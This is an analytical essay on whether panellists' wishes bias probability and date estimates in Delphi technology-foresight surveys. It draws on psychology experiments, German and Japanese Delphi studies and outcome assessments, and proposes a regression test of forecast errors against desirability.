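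Reversed wording can expose careless answers. Suppose half the panel assesses the projection that hydrogen-powered aircraft will carry paying passengers in 2040, and the other half assesses the projection that none will. If the first half gives a probability of 60% and a desirability of +2, the second should give about 40% and −2. Panelists who tick high values for everything might answer 70% and +2 whichever version they see, so the two probabilities would add up to 140% rather than 100%. This check does not detect hope, however. If all the panelists want the aircraft, hope might raise the first probability by ten points and lower the second by ten, and the total would still be 100%.

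Separating the questions is a more direct test of whether the scales influence each other. Organisers can randomly assign half the panel to rate only desirability and the other half to estimate only probability. If the two sets of averages are still correlated across projections, the correlation is not caused by placing the scales next to each other. But analysts can then no longer compare a panellist's wishes with their own forecasts.

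In the remote-work survey, desirability was related to the percentages for 2030 but hardly to those for 2021. If the scales had strongly influenced each other, it should have been related to both. Neighbouring scales therefore probably explain little of the correlation for 2030, although participants may have been less easily influenced when they described their present working lives.

### The same knowledge can raise both ratings

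The same information can make a development seem both more desirable and more likely. In a follow-up survey, NISTEP found that topics related to COVID-19, such as online communication and the management of health crises, received high importance ratings and earlier expected dates. The pandemic had made these technologies more useful and given people a reason to develop them quickly. An expert who noticed both effects would have rated the technologies as more important and expected them sooner, without any wishful thinking.

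Sometimes only some panelists have the information. An engineer who has read about a safer hydrogen tank may give the aircraft higher ratings for both desirability and probability than colleagues who have not. Even the regression with separate terms for each panelist and each projection does not correct for this, because the information concerns one projection and only part of the panel has it.

Outcomes can show whether enthusiasts give higher probabilities because they know more or because they hope the developments will happen. Suppose that, across a hundred projections, the panelists who want each development give it a 70% chance on average, and those who are indifferent give it 50%. If about 70 of the developments happen, the enthusiasts had better information. If about 50 happen, the enthusiasts were too optimistic, and hope becomes a more plausible cause of their higher estimates.

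To avoid waiting until 2040, organisers can include projections that will resolve within a year or two. But panelists who know they will soon be proved right or wrong may be more careful, so a small bias in these forecasts would not rule out a larger one in forecasts for 2040.

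## Experiments on whether wanting or fearing an outcome changes its judged probability

Experimenters can randomly assign people to want an outcome, for example by tossing a coin to decide who gets a prize if a certain team wins. If the people offered the prize then expect a different result from the others, the wish is the likely cause, because funding, knowledge and popularity are the same for both groups. Such experiments show that people readily predict the outcome they want. When people state a probability instead, the effect is much smaller and often absent.

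### Cards that win or lose a point

The standard design dates from a 1951 experiment by Marks, which Krizan and Windschitl describe in their review. Marks gave children pairs of card packs and told them what share of each pack was picture cards (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%). Both packs in a pair had the same share, but drawing a picture card won a point with one pack and lost a point with the other. Before each draw, the children said whether they expected a picture card. With the 10% packs, almost half of the children expected a picture card when it would win a point, and none did when it would lose a point.

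Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected the marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants may have stated their hopes, since they had no reason to separate them from their expectations. Later experimenters therefore told participants to be accurate or paid them for correct predictions, and the effect persisted. Participants might also have believed they could influence the card by drawing it themselves. Budescu and Bruderman tested this by having the experimenter draw for some participants. In two of their three experiments, it made no difference who drew.

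### Predictions are more biased than probabilities

Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments in a meta-analysis, which pools results and gives larger studies more weight. They left out Marks's study because its effect was far larger than the others and its participants were children.

| Event and type of answer | Samples | Participants | Effect of desirability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
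| Game of chance, yes-or-no prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Game of chance, probability or confidence | 9 | 286 | *g* = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Contest or other realistic event, probability | 5 | 409 | *g* = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is a moderate effect. If 40% of people predict a card when they do not want it, about 60% will predict it when they want it. The statistic *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small. In games of chance, wishes had no average effect on judged probabilities, and half of the individual results pointed toward pessimism.

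People who know that half the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for the probability of drawing a marked card. If they must predict yes or no instead, both guesses are equally likely to be right, so they lose nothing by predicting the outcome they want. Windschitl and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, call this biased guessing. They argue that people often judge the odds realistically but guess in the desired direction when the choice feels arbitrary.

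The difference also appears when nobody supplies the odds. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, assigned 269 students to one of two basketball teams by coin toss and promised them a candy bar if their team won. The students watched a recorded game up to the last ten seconds, when one team led by a point. Among those asked which team would win, 75% chose their own, compared with 49% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Both groups had only two options, so a finer response scale cannot explain the difference. In another of their studies, participants thought that being asked for a prediction invited a hunch more than being asked for a likelihood did.

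A second contest produced some bias in likelihood judgments too. Park and colleagues showed students pictures of an endurance race in which a runner called Hobie led and another, Cody, was close behind. Each student was assigned a runner. Students whose runner lost would have to write about a defeat of their own, while the others would rate pictures such as animal memes. The table gives the percentage of students who favoured Cody.

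| Question | Students assigned to Cody | Students assigned to Hobie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win? | 82% | 17% | 65 points |
| Who is more likely to win? (two options) | 44% | 15% | 29 points |
| Who is more likely to win? (six-point scale) | 40% | 16% | 24 points |

Asking about likelihood cut the difference by more than half but left a sizeable bias. Most students assigned to Hobie favoured him whichever question they were asked, because he was already ahead. The question mattered for those assigned to Cody, whose hopes conflicted with the evidence.

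Experts can also make predictions that contradict their own probability estimates. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Milkov in which many petroleum experts predicted that an exploration well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%.

This is a good reason for Delphi studies to ask for a probability from 0 to 100% rather than whether something will happen, though the resulting numbers may still be biased. The experiments with realistic events are a better guide than the card games, because panelists judging hydrogen aircraft have no known odds to work from. If panelists' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, a *g* of 0.20 is a difference of four points between people who want an outcome and people who want the opposite. If hope and dread contribute equally, each shifts the estimate by only two points from what an indifferent panelist would give.

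Those four points are a rough guide at best, because the five results ranged from −0.21 to 1.30. The largest came from a darts contest between two arbitrarily formed teams, in which participants gave their own team better chances of winning. The negative result came from a trivia contest in which participants earned more if their teammate won. They were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. They may have thought mostly about how their teammate would do and forgotten that the opponent faced the same questions.

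None of these experiments included a question about realisation dates. "When will hydrogen aircraft enter service?" sounds more like a request for a prediction than "How likely is it by 2040?", so respondents may be more likely to answer it with a hunch. This is still a guess, since the survey for Horizon Europe found no consistent link between desirability and dates.

### Wishes may influence which evidence people think of

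*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reports seven experiments, which found at most slight evidence that desirability raises a judged probability. In the first four, participants looked at a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours. They did not give higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

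The next two experiments used short stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Details that made one side more appealing did not make participants think it more likely to win. A slight effect appeared only when the experimenters promised a prize if a particular side won. In the last experiment, participants estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those who would get a prize for a large move did not rate a large move as more likely than those who would get one for a small move did. The most accurate participant would also receive $20, and participants' comments suggested that this incentive may have suppressed any bias.

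Bar-Hillel and Budescu conclude that wishes can bias which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge a given body of evidence. If so, Delphi studies are open to this bias, because panelists draw most of their evidence from memory. An engineer who wants hydrogen aircraft may overlook the lack of liquid hydrogen at airports, but she should give the same probability as an indifferent colleague if both have the same list of facts.

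A 1999 experiment by Klein, included in Krizan and Windschitl's meta-analysis, casts some doubt on the second half of that conclusion. Participants judged who would win a ten-trial contest and would receive $15 if a particular competitor won. Their wishes had no effect on their judgments until they learned who had won the first trial. They then appeared to give that result more weight if the competitor they favoured had won. This suggests that people who want different outcomes can also interpret the same evidence differently, so giving all panelists the same summary of the facts may not be enough to prevent desirability bias.

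### A stake may raise the probability of good and bad outcomes alike

In *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, Vosgerau (2010) argues that people with something at stake become aroused and mistake this arousal for a sign that the event is likely. In his four studies, arousal raised likelihood judgments, and the mistake occurred with both desirable and undesirable events. One study found both optimism and pessimism among soccer fans. Vosgerau concludes that pessimism may be as common as optimism in judged probabilities.

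This creates a problem for experiments that only compare a gain with a loss. Suppose people would give an event a 40% chance if it did not matter to them, and 48% whether it would win or lose them money. The stake would have raised both estimates by eight percentage points, but the experiment could not detect this without a neutral condition.

In the six Delphi panels analysed by Ecken and colleagues, panelists rated undesirable projections as less probable than neutral ones, whereas a stake effect alone would have had the opposite effect. Arousal may still have raised some estimates without outweighing whatever lowered the rest. It is probably weaker in a Delphi study than in a football stadium, since few panelists will get excited while answering a questionnaire about 2040.

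### Severe outcomes and the cost of being wrong

Fear can raise a judged probability for a more deliberate reason, as in the severity effect that Harris and colleagues observed. In seven studies reported in Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), participants estimated a probability from a picture. They rated bad outcomes as more likely than neutral ones when there was some indication that people could influence the event. Harris found no effect in four further studies with good outcomes.

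Harris favours an explanation from Weber (1994), *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*. Someone unsure of a probability can err in either direction, and one error may do far more harm than the other. A patient who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups. Weber reports that people who thought themselves equally likely to get skin cancer and an upset stomach took "slight chance" to mean a higher probability for the cancer.

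A short calculation shows how large the shift can be. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of a week-long blackout could be anything from 0 to 20%, with every value equally plausible. If each point of error costs the same in both directions, her best answer is the middle of the range, 10%. If underestimating by a point costs *u* and overestimating by a point costs *o*, the answer with the lowest expected cost is the one that has a share of

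*u* / (*u* + *o*)

of her range below it. When underestimating is three times as costly, that share is three-quarters, and she should answer 15%. If she knew that the chance was exactly 10%, the range would shrink to a point and the costs would make no difference. They would also make no difference if nobody could do anything about the blackout, because a wrong estimate would then cost nothing. This fits the finding that controllable events produced the effect.

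Weber applies the same idea to people who represent different sides. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner, participants judged the true price of a used car from several estimates of its value. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones. A safety regulator and an aircraft manufacturer on the same Delphi panel could differ similarly, even if they agree on the evidence.

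The explanation fits good outcomes less well. Weber expected people to overestimate the probability of these too, because confidence can help bring about what one hopes for. He cites a study by Cohen and Wallsten in which people took probability words to mean higher numbers when the outcome was better. Harris's four studies found no such effect.

Harris regards the severity effect as a rational response to uncertainty, and it may well be for someone deciding whether to have a check-up. In a Delphi study, the higher estimate causes trouble because the person who makes it is not the one who acts on it. If the engineer answers 15% to be safe and the ministry then adds its own safety margin, they allow for the same danger twice. Human action can influence most of the harms in a technology survey, from blackouts to AI catastrophe, so the effect should appear in estimates of them. Organisers could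 reduce it by asking for a plausible range as well as a best estimate, and by telling panellists that the ministry will make its own allowance for the consequences of error.

### Anxiety can also lower the probability

The largest recent set of experiments found that fear had the opposite effect. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested 1,714 people in five experiments. In the first, participants briefly saw a striped pattern and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On some trials a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, and on others a right tilt did. Participants could not avoid the shock and earned more by answering correctly, but they were still less accurate when the pattern was the threatening one.

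Three more experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and found the same tendency. In the first experiment, participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 50 to 100%, and these ratings gave similar results to their choices between left and right.

Engelmann and colleagues describe a person who weighs the comfort of a hopeful belief against its cost. In their model, the amount of wishful thinking is

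*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*).

*W* is how much more strongly the person believes the correct answer when it is harmless than when it is threatening. The numerator contains the person's tendency to suffer in anticipation (*σ*), the chance of harm after a threatening pattern (*q*) and how bad the harm would be (*Z*). The denominator contains the bonus for accuracy (*M*) and the mental difficulty of deceiving oneself (*λ*), which is greater when the evidence is clear. The model therefore predicts more wishful thinking when the harm is worse, the evidence is vaguer or the bonus is smaller.

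Only the prediction about vague evidence was well supported. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but had no clear effect on their wishful thinking. Increasing the bonus for accuracy by a factor of up to 200 did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. In the fourth, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether a picture contained more red or blue dots, so effort could improve their answers. Larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Paying experts to be accurate may therefore do little unless they can use the extra effort to find better evidence.

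The fifth experiment, with 600 participants, described the same kind of payments as either losses or gains. Participants showed wishful thinking with losses and some pessimism with gains. This may explain why earlier laboratory studies, nearly all of which used gains, had such mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues note that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) failed to replicate an effect reported by Mayraz and found pessimism instead, and that Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. *Not by desire alone* presents the evidence more confidently, saying that later demonstrations have eased the doubts raised by the 2007 meta-analysis. It adds people's desire for consistency among their thoughts as another source of the bias.

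Control over the outcome could explain why fear lowered judged probabilities in these experiments and raised them in Harris's. Underestimating a threat is dangerous when people can act on it, but a hopeful belief makes waiting easier when they can do nothing else. The tasks also differed in other ways, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varies only control.

### Feelings about a technology as a whole

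People may also judge a bad outcome by how they feel about the technology behind it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. People who like something tend to judge it more beneficial and less risky, and people who dislike it tend to do the reverse. A panelist who loves aviation may therefore overestimate the benefits of hydrogen aircraft and underestimate the risk of a fuel tank exploding.

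The affect heuristic differs from desirability bias in a way that a Delphi study could test. Nobody wants a hydrogen aircraft's tank to explode, so desirability bias should lower everyone's estimate, including those of people who oppose the aircraft. Under the affect heuristic, opponents should give the explosion a higher probability than supporters do. Both groups would give the explosion the lowest desirability rating, so organisers would also need to ask how panelists feel about hydrogen aircraft in general.

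Strong fear can also make people pay little attention to probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people facing a frightening risk often exaggerate the benefits of preventing it because they neglect how unlikely it is. A frightened panelist might answer 1% when careful thought would have led to 0.01%. The two answers look almost the same on a scale from 0 to 100%, but the first implies a hundred times as many expected disasters.

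### Football fans and investment managers

Wishes that people have held for years may be harder to correct than those created in an experiment with a candy bar. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) had football fans predict games throughout a season. Despite extensive feedback and an incentive to be accurate, the fans were as optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers traced this optimism to desire by comparing predictions across match-ups and fans with different preferences. A later study by Simmons and Massey, cited by Engelmann and colleagues, found that incentives of up to $50 did not correct fans' optimism about their own team.

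Massey and colleagues had expected experience to help fans tell strong teams from weak ones, but also to give them more material to justify the prediction they prefer. An expert could likewise become better at ranking technologies by probability while still overestimating the probability of all the ones she wants.

The evidence on professional forecasters is weaker than the evidence on fans. Krizan and Windschitl cite a 1997 study by Olsen, which found that investment managers also tended to expect what they preferred. This shows that training and experience do not remove the association between preference and expectation. But Olsen did not assign the preferences at random, so the managers' knowledge could explain both.

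### From the laboratory to forecasts for 2040

The experiments show that a wish can change an expectation even when the wish carries no information about the outcome. We cannot infer from them how large the bias is in a Delphi study, or even assume that it is at least as large as in the laboratory. An expert who has spent twenty years on hydrogen tanks wants them to succeed far more than a student wants a candy bar, but her knowledge may keep her estimate close to the evidence.

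The time scale also differs. Participants in the shock experiment waited at most eight seconds to learn what would happen, and a panelist is unlikely to feel that kind of anxiety about 2040. But evidence about 2040 is much vaguer than a tilted pattern, and vagueness was the condition that most reliably increased wishful thinking.

Participants in most of these experiments also could not influence the outcome, whereas some experts forecast technologies they are building themselves. These experts' forecasts may combine wishful thinking with overconfidence, which Gneezy and Hoffman (2022) treat as the other cause of excessive optimism.

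Experimenters could get closer to a Delphi study by asking specialists to judge projections that resolve within a year and giving them a stake in the outcome, such as a donation to a cause each specialist values. The donation would be made for a randomly chosen half if the projection came true, and for the other half if it did not. If the two groups gave different probabilities, the experiment would show that a new wish can influence expert estimates. It would not measure the effect of wishes the specialists already had, because experimenters cannot randomly assign the careers that shape those wishes.

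## Optimism among involved experts and forecasts checked against outcomes

Specialists in a technology tend to be more optimistic about it than other experts, and respondents to national surveys have predicted that some technologies would arrive much earlier than they did. Neither finding shows that the forecasters' wishes were the cause. To test this, researchers would have to check whether forecast errors were larger for the developments that panelists wanted more, and nobody appears to have done this for a Delphi survey.

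### Specialists in business were the most optimistic

Because researchers can't assign careers at random, they compare panelists who are close to a technology with panelists who are not. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, made this comparison using panelists' ratings of their own knowledge in the German technology Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998. The higher panelists rated their knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people working in business were more optimistic than people in academia or administration. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how innovative it was, and the prospects of leading in its commercial use.

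Tichy attributes the optimism to the experts' involvement and to their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to realise an innovation and get people to adopt it. Only involvement has much to do with the experts' wishes. The optimism was also stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, which fits the explanation about adoption rather well. For example, a joint ticketing system for trains and aircraft needs no scientific breakthrough, but dozens of companies have to change how they work before passengers can use it. A specialist who knows that the software is easy to write may overlook the changes those companies have to make.

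The greater optimism in business has several possible explanations. People in business may want the innovation more because they will profit from it, or may have reasons to promote it. They may also know about products that their firms haven't announced. Comparing panelists with each other can't separate these explanations or show which group's forecasts were more accurate.

Specialists can also be too optimistic because of who chooses to specialise. Suppose five young engineers judge the chance that hydrogen aircraft will enter service by 2040. The evidence supports 50%, and their estimates are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. The two most doubtful go to work on batteries. The other three spend their careers on hydrogen, and their average estimate is 60%. A Delphi organiser who recruits only hydrogen specialists will get an answer ten percentage points too high, although none of the five let hope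 influence an estimate.

This kind of selection would produce Tichy's correlation between knowledge and optimism. It also supports his advice to mix experts with different levels of knowledge and different employers, because including the two engineers who left would bring the average back to 50%.

### General attitudes to the future mattered less

Another German survey suggests that a panelist's general outlook has little influence on technology forecasts. Blind, Cuhls and Grupp (2001) studied Delphi '98, which the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research ran for the federal research ministry. The survey collected forecasts for the next 30 years in twelve fields over two rounds, according to the conference version of the study, *The Influence of Personal Attitudes on the Estimation of the Future Development* (1998).

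Besides judging technologies, the experts gave their views on megatrends, which are broad long-term changes in society and the world. They largely agreed on some megatrends and held opposite opinions on others. Blind and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together, to identify five types of expert. The types generally did not differ in how they judged developments in science and technology, though they did differ on specific topics.

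This is compatible with Tichy's result because the two studies compared different things. Panelists' views of where the world is heading are a poor guide to whether they work on a given technology. Someone can be pessimistic about the world economy and still badly want hydrogen aircraft to succeed. If hope influences forecasts mainly through attachment to a particular technology, sorting panelists by their views on megatrends would mostly fail to detect that influence. The exceptions on specific topics might be cases where views on a megatrend and a technology are closely connected, as they may be for climate change and nuclear power.

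The five types were also spread unevenly across the twelve fields. If one type dominates a field, comparing types will hardly show how that type's attitudes influence the field's median forecast. This is another form of the problem of shared desirability.

### How many forecasts should come true

*The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the expert estimates from the national programme. To judge from outcomes whether such estimates were too early, analysts first have to work out how many of the statements should have come true by a given year.

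Suppose that expert panels assess 60 statements and give 40 of them a realisation date of 2020 or earlier. The number that come true by 2020 need not be close to 40, even if the experts are perfectly calibrated. If a realisation date is the year in which a statement's chance of having come true reaches 50%, each of those 40 has at least a 50% chance of coming true by 2020, and each of the other 20 has a smaller chance. In the extreme case, where the chances are 50% for the first group and 0% for the second, about 20 of the 60 would come true, or a third. With more typical chances of 70% and 25%, about 33 would come true, or 55%.

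In this example, a realisation rate well below a third would suggest that the dates were too early, while a rate of 50% would not. A single event, such as a recession, can also delay all the forecast developments in a field, so a hundred late statements may amount to only a few independent mistakes.

### What the Japanese figure of 70% includes

Japan has the longest record of checking its Delphi surveys. The realisation rate for the first five surveys is about 70%, but this includes topics that came true only partly and would be much lower without them. The table shows the status of each survey's topics about twenty years later, as reported by the Institute for Future Engineering.

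| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The same assessment of the fifth survey would let a critic report a success rate of 10% and a defender report one of 68%.

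The decline in full realisation could reflect changes in the topics rather than growing optimism among Japanese experts. The institute found that topics the panels expected relatively soon fell from 24% of the first survey to less than 2% of the fifth, so the later panels made fewer easy forecasts. The organisers also raised the share of topics about widespread use, as opposed to development or first practical application, from 19% to 27%. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is harder to judge, and the assessors often called such topics partly realised.

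NISTEP published a newer assessment in August 2023, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. It is based on the *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) by the Institute for Future Technology (the same institute under another English name). The assessment covered 1,596 topics from the three surveys of the 1990s and early 2000s, and again found that about 70% had come true at least partly. The match is partly a coincidence, because the sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that earlier assessors had already judged unrealised, as well as topics whose targets the organisers had raised between surveys.

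The Institute for Future Technology first searched press releases and news articles for evidence that each topic had come true. Where these didn't settle the matter, it sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of earlier foresight exercises then reviewed the results. This procedure is sensible, but hope can influence it too. Companies write press releases to present their products as successes, and experts may be generous when they judge whether their own field has achieved what was forecast. Both would make the old forecasts look more accurate than they were and hide some of the optimism the assessment might otherwise reveal.

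### Dates that move as fast as the calendar

The Japanese assessors did not compare expected dates with actual ones because, Yokoo explains, it is sometimes hard to say exactly when a topic came true. But some technologies appeared in more than one survey, and the answers show how the expected dates changed.

| Survey | Preventing the spread of cancer in the body | Traffic control across a city |
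|---|---|---|
| 1971 | – | 1983 (12 years ahead) |
| 1977 | 1993 (16 years ahead) | 1996 (19 years ahead) |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 (17 or 21 years ahead) | 1997 (15 years ahead) |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 (15 or 18 years ahead) | 1998 (11 years ahead) |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 (15 or 19 years ahead) | 2003 (11 years ahead) |

The cancer topic has two dates in some years because the organisers put it to experts in two fields. The wording of both topics also changed a little between surveys. Even so, from 1977 to 1992 the expected date for cancer moved 14 or 18 years later, so the experts thought the goal was about as far away in 1992 as in 1977. In the ninth survey, in 2009, they expected a drug to prevent the spread of cancer by 2023 and its general clinical use by 2032.

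Shared desirability could explain why the dates for stopping cancer from spreading kept moving, since almost everyone wants that. It is a less likely explanation for traffic control, where the dates also kept moving, because experts have much less reason to feel strongly about traffic lights. Repeated topics are also an unrepresentative sample of forecasts. Organisers usually have no reason to ask again about a technology that arrived on time, so the topics repeated from one survey to the next are mostly the late ones.

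### Some forecasts were too late

A general wish for technological progress would make forecasts too early, but Japanese experts also forecast dates that were too late for many topics. In 1997, shortly before Dolly the cloned sheep was announced, experts in the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo reports that 20 to 30% of the topics that panels expected to be realized after the twenty-year assessment had already been at least partly realized by then. More recently, experts have also forecast dates that were too late for some AI milestones.

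A well-calibrated panel will see some technologies arrive early, because a median date of 2015 should leave a fair chance of arrival by 2009. A figure of 20 to 30% is therefore not evidence of pessimism. The differences between fields are more informative. In the fifth survey, 46 life-science topics had forecast dates after 2010, and assessors judged that 29 of them had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and space, which also had many distant topics, only one or two had done so.

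Experts presumably want medical advances at least as much as they want space stations. If shared desirability were the main influence on these dates, the life-science forecasts should have been among those most often too early. Yokoo suggests instead that Delphi surveys are poor at predicting breakthroughs, and that experts in long-running fields may assume out of habit that everything takes a long time. A median also hides the minority who foresee a breakthrough.

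The assessors' standards weaken this evidence. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that were counted as coming true more than five years early, but the assessors had judged all thirteen only partly realised. One was space tourism around the earth. Another was balancing the earth's heat budget through natural energy and lower heat emissions, which the panel had expected in 2016 and the assessors considered partly realised in 2009. A stricter assessor might have said that neither had happened.

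### Right about the need, wrong about the device

Forecasters can predict what people will need but choose the wrong technology for it. In 1992, Japanese experts expected that by 2004 an international network using ISDN, a standard for sending data over digital telephone lines, would connect almost every country. The assessors counted this forecast as unrealised because an alternative technology had appeared. But the same series of surveys had foreseen online shopping, travel booking and information services from the start, and people got all of these through the internet.

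Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, consider this kind of mistake central. They compared the findings of a foresight exercise on medical devices with what had happened since. They found both false positives, where experts expected something that did not happen, and false negatives, where experts missed something that did. They attribute these errors to cognitive and motivational biases, which they trace to experts' inability to reason consistently about functions. For hydrogen aircraft, reasoning about functions would mean thinking about how to carry enough energy on board at a low weight, rather than how to improve a hydrogen tank.

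Desirability bias could lead an engineer who has worked on hydrogen tanks for twenty years to overestimate the chances of her own design and dismiss a new battery that would make it obsolete. But she might make the same mistakes because she knows a lot about tanks and little about batteries. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how much she wanted each technology to succeed when she made the forecast.

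### Early dates without wishful thinking

Tichy's explanation about adoption problems could account for a large part of the early dates. Suppose an engineer expects a working hydrogen aircraft in 2032, then allows four years for certification and three for airlines to place orders and train crews, which gives 2039. If airports also need six years after the first orders to build a hydrogen supply, and she overlooks this, her date will be several years too early whether she wants the aircraft, dreads it or doesn't care.

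The reasons given for unrealised topics in the Japanese surveys only partly support this explanation. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and construction, where adoption requires heavy investment. But technical problems were the most common reason overall, and in medicine and health care they were cited for more than 75% of unrealised topics. The medical experts underestimated how hard the science was, and there was no finished technology to adopt.

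Vague statements can make forecast dates look too early because panelists and assessors may have different events in mind. Suppose a panelist correctly predicts that the first ten passengers will fly on a hydrogen aircraft in 2035. If an assessor takes "hydrogen aircraft come into use" to mean regular service at major airports, the forecast will count as years too early. Among its partly realised topics, the latest Japanese assessment has a category for those that are unclearly defined but have come true to some extent. Sackman criticised Delphi studies in 1975 for ambiguous results from vague questions.

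Overconfidence is another possible cause. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, despite strong incentives to be accurate. Overconfidence alone should produce errors in both directions, so it can't explain why a survey's forecasts are too early overall. But the officials were also especially prone to false positives, too readily judging statements to be true. Technology experts with the same habit would expect too many projections to come true by a given year, whether or not they wanted them to.

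Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgments. Organisers could give similar training to half of a Delphi panel before the first round. If the trained half gave later dates for both wanted and unwanted projections, the habit would be a better explanation than desirability bias.

### Forecasts that serve the forecaster

Panelists could also deliberately give dates that are too early, for example to win research funds. This is most tempting when they think officials will act on the results, as NISTEP intends officials to do.

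Experts have less incentive to give falsely early dates to attract funding when the survey is large and anonymous. Japan's fifth survey had 2,385 responses, so one panelist's early date could barely move the median. If a false forecast attracts money, the whole field benefits, including competitors who answered honestly. In a panel of fifteen, one answer has more influence, and people from the same firm or institute may make up a large part of the group. Experts may also repeat dates from their own grant proposals without intending to deceive the organisers, and may come to believe a date after writing it in enough proposals.

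Strategic forecasters do not always prefer early dates. A firm about to launch a product may want competitors to think the technology is ten years away. A manufacturer may assign a low probability to harm from its product to avoid regulation. A scientist applying for long-term support needs a date close enough to interest the ministry but far enough away that it will not expect results soon. The cancer forecasts stayed about fifteen to twenty years ahead, which would have suited such a scientist, but honest forecasters could have produced the same pattern if the problem kept proving harder than they expected.

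Organisers could measure strategic forecasting by randomly deciding whose answers go to the ministry and telling panelists which group they are in. Everyone would answer the same questions, and those whose answers stayed with the researchers would have little reason to exaggerate. If the other group gave earlier dates, strategy would be the likely cause, because hope should influence both groups equally.

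An easier approach is to ask panelists how much influence they think the survey has. Yoda (2012), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, asked similar questions of experts who had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises between 1996 and 2007. Organisers could link such answers to each expert's forecasts and check whether those who believed in the survey's influence gave earlier dates for technologies in their own field than in other fields. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised test, because people who are optimistic about technology may also be more inclined to believe that surveys have influence.

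### Do the errors grow with desirability?

To find out whether hope contributed to early dates, researchers need desirability ratings from the time of the forecast. Let the error for a projection be the year in which it came true minus the year the panel expected, so that a positive error means the forecast was too early. The test is then a regression across projections:

errorⱼ = *α* + *β* · *d*ⱼ + noise

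Here *d*ⱼ is the panel's average desirability rating for projection *j*, with 0 as neutral. The constant *α* is the average error for projections the panel rated neutral. It captures whatever makes all dates too early, such as overlooked adoption problems. The coefficient *β* is the additional error in years for each step up in desirability.

The table shows two invented surveys with equal numbers of projections at each rating. In both, the forecasts were six years too early on average.

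| Desirability rating at the time | Error in survey A | Error in survey B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 years | 2 years |
| 0 | 6 years | 6 years |
| +2 | 6 years | 10 years |

Survey A has a *β* of zero, so there is no sign of desirability bias in its errors. In survey B, *β* is two years per step. A retrospective assessment provides roughly the average error, which is not enough to tell the two surveys apart.

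The test improves on a correlation between desirability and probability because it does not count well-founded expectations of wanted developments as bias. If panelists correctly foresee that governments will fund a wanted technology, they will forecast an earlier date and be right, so the funding adds no error. Because the test uses outcomes, it can also detect bias from desires that panelists share, which comparisons between panelists miss.

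It still has weaknesses. If the technologies people want are also the hardest to develop, as cures for cancer may be, *β* will be too large. If an optimistic forecast attracts money that speeds up the technology, *β* will be too small. Strategic forecasters also tend to favour developments they want, so a positive *β* could reflect strategy as well as sincere hope. Projections that have not yet come true need special treatment. If a panel expected a vaccine in 2003 and there is still none in 2026, the error is at least 23 years, but its full size is unknown. Leaving such cases out would remove the worst forecasts from the data.

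Researchers can also run the test with probabilities, but they need many projections. Suppose a panel gives every projection a 60% chance, and 60% of the neutral ones come true but only 50% of the wanted ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 400 projections of each kind, even if the outcomes were independent. Japan's fifth survey had 1,149 topics, so a national programme could in principle supply enough wanted ones. Neutral and unwanted topics would be harder to find in surveys designed around goals.

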